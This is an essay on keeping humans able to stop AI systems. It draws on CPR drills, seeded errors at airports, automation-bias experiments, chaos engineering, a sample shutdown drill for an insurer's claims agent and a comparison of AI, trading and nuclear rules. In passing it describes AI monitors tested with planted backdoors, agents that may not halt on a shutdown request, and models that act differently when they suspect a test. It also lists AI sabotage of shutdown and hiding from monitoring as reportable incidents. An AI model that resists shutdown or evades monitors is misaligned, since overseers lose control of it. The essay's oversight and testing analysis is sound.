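Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful comparison from outside AI because people learn it in a classroom, may not need it for years and then have to start within seconds.

In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training* (2026), Moll, Riessen and colleagues randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to two training schedules. One group had about two hours of teaching and practice, then worked through a single resuscitation scenario for 10–15 minutes every four weeks. The other group had one full day of training. A year later, six experts who didn't know which schedule each person had followed scored videos of their performance on a scale of 1 to 5. The average had risen from 3.7 to 4.7 with monthly practice and from 3.8 to 4.2 with the single day. The gap was widest for skills such as leadership, teamwork and decision-making (4.8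 against 3.9). The monthly group also started CPR in 13 seconds instead of 18.

The monthly sessions totaled only two or three hours over the year, so the monthly group probably did better with less training time. But the final test used the same scenario that this group had rehearsed every month. About two-thirds of the participants had also resuscitated a real patient in the three months or so before the study, so most were already using the skill. Moll and colleagues describe a Danish study closer to real conditions, which covered 157 cardiac arrests in hospitals. The longest pause in compressions was shorter when the team leader had trained in a simulator within the past six months. Years of experience as a team leader made no clear difference.

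At the end of the German trial, the two groups felt about equally confident. Asking operators whether they feel ready to shut down a system may therefore reveal little about whether they are.

CPR skills deteriorate within months without practice, according to research that Moll and colleagues review. European guidelines recommend retraining every two years, which may be too seldom. *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* tested teams in German doctors' practices, most of which had trained within the previous three years. They often pressed on the wrong part of the chest and not deeply enough. About three hours of on-site training improved many of these skills.

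Nobody has settled how often people should practise. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between intervals of three and six months, with average scores of 96% and 95%. A review of CPR training for children's emergencies, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, is more favourable to monthly practice, reporting that as little as two minutes a month may help. It also found that frequent sessions can cost more and lead many people to drop out.

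A shutdown procedure takes less physical skill than CPR, but its screens change more often than CPR technique does. An organisation could start with five minutes of practice a month and lengthen the interval only if people can still complete the procedure at the end of it. Operators should begin each session at their ordinary desk and screen, without the instructor opening the right menu for them, so that they practise finding the path.

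### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a fault deliberately placed in the work to see whether people catch and refuse it. Seeded errors give operators a reason to keep looking, and they measure the share of errors operators catch, which a count of refusals can't do.

Many airports seed errors with *threat image projection*, in which a scanner inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was fake. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that officers at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the inserted threats.

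That rate might overstate how well officers spot threats, because some of the images look fake. Officers who rated a sample judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Even if officers caught all of those, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic images to reach 88% overall. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but airport officers know that somebody is planting threats and that missing them has consequences, whereas the testers did not know which behaviour Anthropic was measuring.

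It is harder to show that planted threats make officers better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the American system are secret.

Becker and colleagues' own experiments give better evidence, though from students searching for letters on a screen. In the simplest version, students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones helped students find the T in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In another version, students looked for either a T or an O, and 80% of the planted letters were of one kind. Detection rose from about 71% to 79% for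 that letter and from 67% to 70% for the other, a rise that could be chance. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

Errors seeded in an AI system's output should resemble the errors the system actually makes. If a bank plants wrong sums in AI-written loan summaries, its staff may get better at checking sums but not at noticing invented sources.

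An organisation may also need to plant a lot of errors to improve vigilance. In the first experiment, the 50 planted letters raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the detection model used earlier for refusals, the operator catches about one of 30 real errors in 10,000 outputs. Raising the error rate to 2% would take about 174 planted errors. The operator would then catch about five of the real errors, but would also make 16 unnecessary refusals. The model includes only the change in how suspicious the operator is, so it may understate the benefit if planted errors also teach people where to look.

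Measuring vigilance takes fewer planted errors than improving it, but more than a few. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* advises combining results until the sample is large enough. If an officer's true detection rate is 88%, their score on 20 planted images could easily fall anywhere from 75% to 100%.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of their internal AI agents' activity and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. People at OpenAI and Anthropic review less than 0.01% of what these agents do, and AI monitors check most of the rest. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested the AI monitors with planted failures, but they say that nobody has run or published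 a comparable test of the human reviewers. They also suggest giving senior staff deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, for example to start a large training run, and counting how often the staff overrule the agents.

Planting flaws across all activity tests the whole system but gives little information about how well the reviewers catch them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff read about 50 records a week out of 50 to 100 million. A planted flaw that the monitor misses will almost never reach a person. To measure the reviewers' detection rate, the company would have to put flaws directly into the queue of 50. Five a week would make 260 a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewing them would take a tenth of the reviewers' time.

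### Letting operators see the AI fail

Operators who have only worked with a reliable system may have been told that it can fail but never have seen it happen. Trainers can make the system fail during practice, which mainly restores operators' willingness to doubt it. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with ordinary automation, a computer aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs in a simulated spacecraft life-support system.

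In the first experiment, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only warned that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't check the system any more often when the aid reported no problems, so they were no better prepared for an alarm that failed to sound.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 engineering students, all of whom were warned that the aid could fail. During training, half of them saw it miss two of ten faults, and the other half saw it work perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.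 The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single failure during the test had taught the first group nearly as much as training had taught the second.

The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted it and ordered the wrong repair, and practice with missed alarms did not change that rate. A fifth of those who accepted it had looked up all the information needed to prove it wrong, so telling that group to check more carefully would not have been enough.

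These tests took place soon after training, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. In a later experiment, 45 people trained on a similar simulation and returned a week later. Those who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But the Berlin results suggest that training can reduce particular kinds of over-reliance if operators practise with each kind of failure. For an AI claims agent, that would mean practising with at least a missed warning, a plausible but wrong recommendation and a stop button that leaves something running.

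### Breaking a live system on purpose

Some software companies deliberately break their own systems, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Engineers first write down what they expect, for example that if one server fails, another will take over within a minute and customers will notice nothing. They choose a small part of the live service to test and agree on what would make them stop. Then they switch off the server during working hours, when people who can repair it are available. They compare what happened with what they expected and fix whatever surprised them. In a harder version, the organisers may pretend that the engineer who always solves the problem can't be reached.

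A live exercise uses current menus, permissions and telephone numbers, so it is good at exposing out-of-date instructions. It also gives people practice at restarting the system. For example, an insurer could withdraw its AI claims agent's login for one branch during working hours to learn who notices, whether the agent loses access and how the branch copes. The case for such exercises comes mainly from engineering experience, not controlled trials. They suit companies with spare servers and reversible mistakes better than they suit hospitals.

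Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, are a cheaper option. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, their computing suppliers and government agencies hold them regularly, so that staff remember the emergency procedures and the lessons of earlier close calls. The discussion can reveal that two managers each thought the other had the authority to order a shutdown, but staff would have to test the shutdown button to learn that it no longer works.

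### Running for 72 hours without AI

The essay on real and fake fallbacks proposes a much larger exercise, in which an institution proves it can run for 72 hours without AI while under stress. It develops the idea for chemical plants, where AI mostly advises on settings or sorts alarms, and separate safety systems can still shut the equipment down.

The plant would first define the triggers for switching the AI off or restricting it to advice. These would include corrupted sensor data, unstable control, pressure approaching a safety limit, and an operator's sense that the AI's advice doesn't match what the plant is doing. The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant specialist team. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off and when to shut down the plant itself. Security staff would investigate the fault but could not veto urgent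 safety decisions.

The plant would also set a time limit for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes to steady a unit without AI, and test it in a simulator or a controlled drill. Before the AI regained any authority, engineers would have to find the cause of the fault and validate the data and models. The AI would then only make recommendations, which people would compare with their own decisions while they kept running the unit.

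The essay illustrates this with a hypothetical distillation column whose AI has started recommending aggressive settings. When the staff switch it off, the alarm list gets noisier, and a junior operator realises they have only seen the column run without AI on training slides. The staff expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. Because the example is invented, the delay is a guess about what a drill might find, not evidence that real plants have the problem.

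The essay doesn't derive the figure of 72 hours, but a long exercise tests things a short one can't. With 12-hour shifts, a 72-hour exercise covers six of them, so it involves the night crew, several handovers and tired people. But an exercise that long can cause unacceptable delays. The insurer with 50 clerks, which can process only 1,000 of its 10,000 daily claims by hand, would delay 27,000 claims over three days. It could instead give the clerks a random tenth of the claims for three days and leave the rest to the AI. That would test whether the clerks can still do the work, but it wouldn't show the shortage of clerks, which the insurer would have to calculate on paper.

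### A test for one claims agent

A small, repeatable test can show whether the people on duty can stop one AI system. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to approve and pay claims. The insurer builds a copy of the system with the same screens and logins, but with invented customers and a dummy bank account. One afternoon the organisers switch a crew to the copy without telling them and make the agent pay some claims twice. A manager and an engineer know about the test, and an observer records times but gives no help.

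At least one operator should be a recent hire, and some runs should be staffed entirely by people who have never stopped the agent, since staff turnover will eventually produce such a shift. The organisers set the limits beforehand, based on the damage the insurer can tolerate. If the fault would cost £2,000 a minute and the insurer can bear £32,000, payments must stop within 16 minutes. The table divides those 16 minutes between the steps and gives an invented result.

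| What the observer records | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first double payment to the decision to stop | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to find the path, from the decision to pressing the right control | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to effect, from pressing the control to the last payment | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Whether the operator confirmed the stop in the payment log | Within 5 minutes of the last payment | No |

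The crew took too long to find the control, but payments still stopped within the limit, after 15 minutes, because they had noticed the fault quickly. A less obvious fault would have put them over the limit. A test that recorded only the total time would have counted this as a success. The operator also trusted a screen that read "Stopped" and never opened the payment log, so a scheduled run could have resumed the payments an hour later. A clearer label or a better card by the desk would help operators find the control, but they need practice at checking that payments have stopped. If payments had taken too long to stop after the operator used the control, the engineers would have had to fix it, because operators can't speed up a payment queue.

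The insurer should also test separately whether the agent halts when told to. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to do this by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and observing whether the agent halts or carries on. The agent can verify that the request is genuine, so reasonable doubt about who sent it can't explain a refusal to stop. With both tests, the insurer can tell whether a failed stop was the crew's fault or the agent's.

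### What thirty successes prove

Suppose the insurer runs the test 30 times and the crew succeeds every time. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Thirty drills without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. At any higher rate, a clean run of 30 would happen less than one time in 20. Ten clean drills allow a failure rate of up to 26%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%.

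Drills are much better at revealing that a path is unreliable than at proving that it is reliable. If crews fail 30% of the time, ten drills have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. An organisation that has never run a drill will probably learn a lot from its first few.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and represent the shifts on which a real fault might occur. If four of the insurer's five crews always succeed and the night crew always fails, 30 daytime drills would all succeed, but a fault at a random time would have a one-in-five chance of going unstopped. Monthly drills would also take two and a half years to reach 30, by which time the software and many of the staff would have changed. Results from before a redesign of the shutdown screen are weak evidence of how well crews can use the new one. Large organisations can collect results faster by testing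 many crews once each, which also prevents one well-rehearsed crew from dominating the results.

### The costs of practising

Drills take up working time and may interrupt the service. Suppose the insurer runs four a year at £5,000 each, and they raise the chance of stopping a serious fault from 29% to 74%, the figures used at the start for unfamiliar and familiar crews. If such a fault occurs once every five years, the drills let staff stop one extra fault about every 11 years, at a cost of roughly £222,000. They are worth the money if failing to stop a fault would cost more than that.

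A drill can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Knight's smaller loss, in 2011, came from leftover test data. A seeded backdoor that gets past every reviewer will become a real one unless someone removes it before the code is deployed. So organisers need a list of everything they planted, and a person outside the drill who can end it by a separate route.

People can also learn to pass drills without getting better at handling real emergencies. Crews whose drills always involve double payments at two in the afternoon learn to check for them at that time. Varying the fault, the time and the people on duty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate detection in real life, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Operators may also be more willing to stop a system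 when they think nothing real is at stake.

Frequent drills can teach people to ignore the alarm. If an insurer holds 12 unannounced drills a year and has one real emergency, an operator who assumes that every alarm is a drill will be right 92% of the time. This assumption does little harm if operators respond fully anyway, but it is dangerous if they have learned to wait a few minutes for an announcement that it was a test. Airports reduce this risk by recording every planted threat that an officer misses, so officers have a reason to flag anything that looks like a weapon, whether or not they think it is real. An insurer could time every response and wait until the crew has confirmed the stop before announcing that the alarm was a drill. Crews also need a phrase that means "this is real", in case a genuine fault begins during a drill.

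## What laws require: a stop that exists or a stop that people can use

Some managers will run drills because they see the point of them, and others will do so only if a law makes them. A rule on interruption can require up to four things: that a way to interrupt the system exists, that named people are competent to use it, that somebody tests it, and that somebody records the result. A rule that requires only the first leaves to chance whether people can interrupt the system in practice.

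The table compares three documents about AI with two older regimes. The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is only a bill. The older regimes cover algorithmic trading, which is mostly ordinary automation, and nuclear reactors, which aren't an example of AI or of automation going wrong.

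| Rule | Must the path exist? | Must named people be competent? | Must somebody exercise it? | Must somebody record the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Maker tests the system before sale; no drills for users | Automatic logs; no drill records |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | No schedule | Operators' proficiency |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | No | No | Only incidents and government orders |
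| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Yes | Yearly test of continuity plans | Yearly validation report |
| US nuclear operator rule | Other rules require it | Yes, by examination | Yes | Yes, for each operator |

### The AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under point (d), they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because an agent that halts halfway through a batch of payments may cause more problems than one that finishes.

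Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't set an interval for refresher training or require anyone to demonstrate stopping the system. A strict reader could still find a continuing duty in it, because the people a hospital assigns must be competent, and someone who was competent at induction three years ago may not be now. But without a test, the hospital wouldn't know that it was in breach, and an inspector who asked for evidence would probably get a course attendance list.

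Other articles leave the same gap. Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, which can show that the stop button works when an engineer presses it. Deployers who have reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The Act therefore requires a hospital to shut a system down in some circumstances, but not to practise doing so. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but nothing in the Act treats logs that show no stops as a warning.

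None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

NIST's framework is better worded but voluntary. Its item on deactivation, Manage 2.4, calls for mechanisms to be "in place and applied", and responsibilities "assigned and understood", for superseding, disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. An organisation can't show that its staff understand a responsibility just by writing it down. Another item calls for organisations to define, assess and document how they keep operators proficient. But the framework sets no frequency, method or pass mark, so a company that runs monthly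 drills and one that collects signatures on a form could both say they follow it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident became public. It would cover companies that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could update these definitions. As drafted, they describe a few large developers, so a hospital or insurer that only uses such a system would have no duties under the bill.

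The department would have to require covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. "Maintain" implies that the capability must keep working, but the bill doesn't require companies to test it, train anyone to use it or name a person who can order its use. The department would also publish shutdown standards, which could recommend drills, but companies wouldn't have to follow the standards.

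The bill requires a check after the government orders a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. This would confirm the order's effect, but the first inspection could come during an emergency, which is a bad time for it.

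A repair clause weakens the incentive to look for defects early. A company would not be in violation because of a technical defect if it corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its stop, finds it broken and fixes it in time. But because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that never tests its stop faces no repair deadline.

Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents. These include an AI system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides from monitoring, pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Incidents during structured testing would be exempt. A company would not have to report that a crew took three hours to find the right control unless the AI had also done something on the list.

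The penalties might persuade companies to practise anyway. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That maximum is 4% of annual revenue from the system for a company at the revenue threshold, but it would matter less to a much richer company.

Lieu defends the bill by arguing that the government currently has no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world, and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." An episode from June 2026 supports his argument. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A rehearsal would probably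 have exposed this problem, but the bill doesn't require one.

The Senate has had at least one proposal of its own. Feldgoise and colleagues cite Senate bill 5417 as a plan to require a kill switch. In September, Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for such a law.

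### California and the United Kingdom

On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, which was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to implement shutdown capabilities, according to a California Assembly document. The September order began a search for advice, and five days later a requirement for companies to develop an emergency shutoff was still "under consideration" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

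The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports advice given on 18 November that companies should develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut their models down.

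"Demonstrate" is stronger than "maintain", and brings California closer than the House bill to a duty to exercise the stop. Its value would depend on who gives the demonstration, since the engineer who built the switch could show it to an auditor every year without anyone on the night shift ever using it. These are still recommendations. State legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

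The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes the argument that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligence created in the United States. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch against the most advanced foreign models, because British officials can't turn off a data centre in Texas. They could still require companies to block access from Britain, but a dangerous model abroad might do harm even without British customers.

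The objection is much weaker against a duty on organisations that use AI. A British hospital can suspend its own scan-reading tool, and a British insurer can cut its claims agent off from the bank account, wherever the model was built. Parliament could require such organisations, without US agreement, to show that their staff can do this.

### Traders and reactor operators

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have faced stricter rules for years. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires each firm to have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, information that Knight Capital's staff lacked in 2012.

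The regulation also requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill function or direct contact with people who have that access. Firms must define the skills their trading-systems staff need, keep those skills up to date through continuous training, and evaluate them regularly. These rules address turnover better than the AI Act does, because a firm can't meet the contact requirement with someone who has left.

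Firms must also have plans for keeping the business going when systems fail, and must review and test them every year. The plans must include staff training, a policy on using the kill function and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm. Firms also write an annual validation report on their systems and controls. But the regulation does not quite require them to practise using the kill function. A firm could arguably satisfy the testing rule by moving its traders to a backup office for a day, without cancelling any orders.

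The US rule for reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.59, does require people to practise. Every licensed operator must complete consecutive requalification programmes, each lasting no more than two years. They must pass a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The rule also lists procedures to carry out annually or every two years. The annual list includes shutting down the plant and coping with a loss of electrical power, and operators can practise on a simulator. An operator who fails gets more training and another test. The plant keeps each operator's examination answers, test results and records of extra training until the licence is renewed.

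Plants can replace the standard list with an approved programme based on an analysis of the job, so not every operator practises the same things. Operators must still take the yearly test. A companion rule requires them to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active.

These regimes differ partly because they license different things. The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which is good at checking what a manufacturer sells. The nuclear rule treats operators as part of the safety system and requires each of them to pass an examination. This approach would be hard to copy for AI as a whole. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, whose controls change slowly, whereas many thousands of organisations use AI systems that may change every few months.

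### When the government is the operator

A law that lets officials order a shutdown also creates another rarely used way to stop a system, which the officials would have to operate. The first problem is that they may hear of an incident too late. The House bill would give companies 15 days to report one, and California's advisers want to cut the state's limit for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In September, OpenAI's staff took nearly three hours to stop the model that had got online. A government that had heard about it two days later could only have prevented a repeat. Emergency orders therefore suit dangers that last for days, while the response in the first hours depends on the company's staff.

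Officials also leave. If an agency had 20% annual turnover and last issued an order 20 years ago, only 1.2% of its current staff would have been there at the time. If 30 people now handled such orders, there would be a 71% chance that none of them had ever seen one.

A government can also lose the will to use a power. Lawyers call the lapse of a law through long disuse *desuetude*. The legal scholar Richard Albert says constitutional desuetude occurs when politicians knowingly leave a provision unused for so long, and repudiate it so openly, that it no longer binds anyone, although the text remains. The standard example is Canada's power of *disallowance*. The constitution of 1867 lets the federal government annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments did so 112 times, most recently in 1943. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Canada observed that the power was still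 open in law but had in effect fallen into disuse. A cabinet that tried to use it today would face outrage in every province.

An emergency power over AI could lapse in a similar way. Suppose a legislature creates one in 2027 and nobody uses it for 30 years, while hospitals, banks and the government come to depend on the models it covers. An official would then find it easier to ask a company to cooperate voluntarily than to issue the first order under that power, which would cause enormous disruption and which the company would be ready to challenge in court.

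Vague triggers would add to the hesitation. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, makes the same complaint about California's term "emergency" and the phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act, which members of Congress outlined on 19 November. Neither term comes with a test for what evidence would be enough, so the first order would look like a personal decision.

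The comparison with Canada fails in two important ways. Provinces pass laws every year, so federal governments had constant opportunities to disallow them, and not doing so amounted to a decision. A power over AI systems might go unused only because no emergency had arisen, which would not mean that governments had rejected it. Canadians also had a substitute, since courts can strike down provincial laws that breach the constitution. A court case would take far too long to replace an order against an AI system that was already doing damage.

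Canada could also still disallow laws after it was no longer willing to, because doing so takes little more than a formal order. Stopping an AI system requires people who know which company to call, which of its systems is responsible and which kind of stop would be enough. A government could therefore be willing to stop a system but have nobody who knows how.

The House bill would require the rules to be updated every year, a duty that Canada's power lacked. Someone at the agency would then have to think about the law each year, but not about how to carry out an order. A joint exercise would be better practice. Officials would send a mock order to a company, which would stop a test copy of its model and confirm that it had done so. Regular exercises would also make the power seem more normal. Some people would object to that, because a government that finds it easy to turn off AI systems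 might also use the power against a company it dislikes.

### Whether the law should require drills

The best argument for mandatory drills is that only a drill shows whether the people on duty can use a stop. Bureau of AI calls an order that nobody can execute "a paper control". It advises organisations to document who can disable each high-impact system, how long that takes and what else will break. It then recommends holding a discussion exercise, followed by a live drill where feasible, and keeping the results, including the failures.

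Organisations with the most to lose may do this voluntarily, but they don't bear all the losses. In the earlier example, an insurer spent £20,000 a year on drills that raised the chance of stopping a serious fault from 29% to 74%. The drills prevent 45% of the damage, so they are worth their cost if such faults would otherwise cause more than about £44,000 of damage a year on average. If customers and other outsiders suffer nine-tenths of that damage, the insurer saves money by drilling only when the total is above about £444,000. Between those two figures, drills would benefit society but the insurer has no financial reason to run them, so a legal duty would help.

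Competition is another reason to require drills. A company that takes its service offline for a drill may lose annoyed customers to a rival that never does. Requiring every company to hold drills removes that disadvantage.

By the same arithmetic, requiring drills of everyone would be a mistake. If a system's faults could cause only £5,000 of damage a year, drills that cost £20,000 are a waste, and a small organisation might respond by giving up a useful tool. Live drills can also harm people. Turning off a hospital's AI to prove that staff can do it may delay a diagnosis. The House bill would sensibly require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the shutdown rules.

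Critics of mandatory drills can also point out that organisations will aim to pass them. Suppose half of a company's crews can stop the system 90% of the time and the other half 30%. If a fault occurs at random, there is a 60% chance that the crew on duty can stop the system. But if the company chooses who performs the annual drill, it can pick one of its better crews, and the regulator will see a success rate of 90%. The drill would then be worse than useless, because it would persuade the regulator, and perhaps the company's own directors, that they need not worry about the other crews.

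This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to badly designed rules. The nuclear rule largely avoids the problem by testing every operator. Where that costs too much, a regulator could pick the shift at random and give an hour's notice. The choice of observer matters too. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Rif Saurous of the AI evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to get more work. California's advisers suggest considering having state officials assign auditors.

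The consequences of failing a drill also affect how honestly organisations run drills. Managers who face a fine for failure will choose easy faults and warn the crew, while those who face no consequences may not bother to fix what went wrong. The House bill's 30-day clause would work much better alongside a duty to test. A company would have to look for defects, could report them without being punished, and would then have 30 days to fix them. That is enough time to relabel a menu or repair a switch, but perhaps not to retrain a night shift, so the clause would need a longer limit for gaps in staff knowledge.

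A reasonable duty would exempt most AI systems and cover only those that can do serious harm to outsiders faster than anyone could reverse it. It would set a time limit for stopping the system and let the organisation choose whether to meet it with better labels, more practice or an automatic stop. It would also require the organisation to repeat its shutdown drill after a major change to the software or staff, even if the last drill had gone perfectly.
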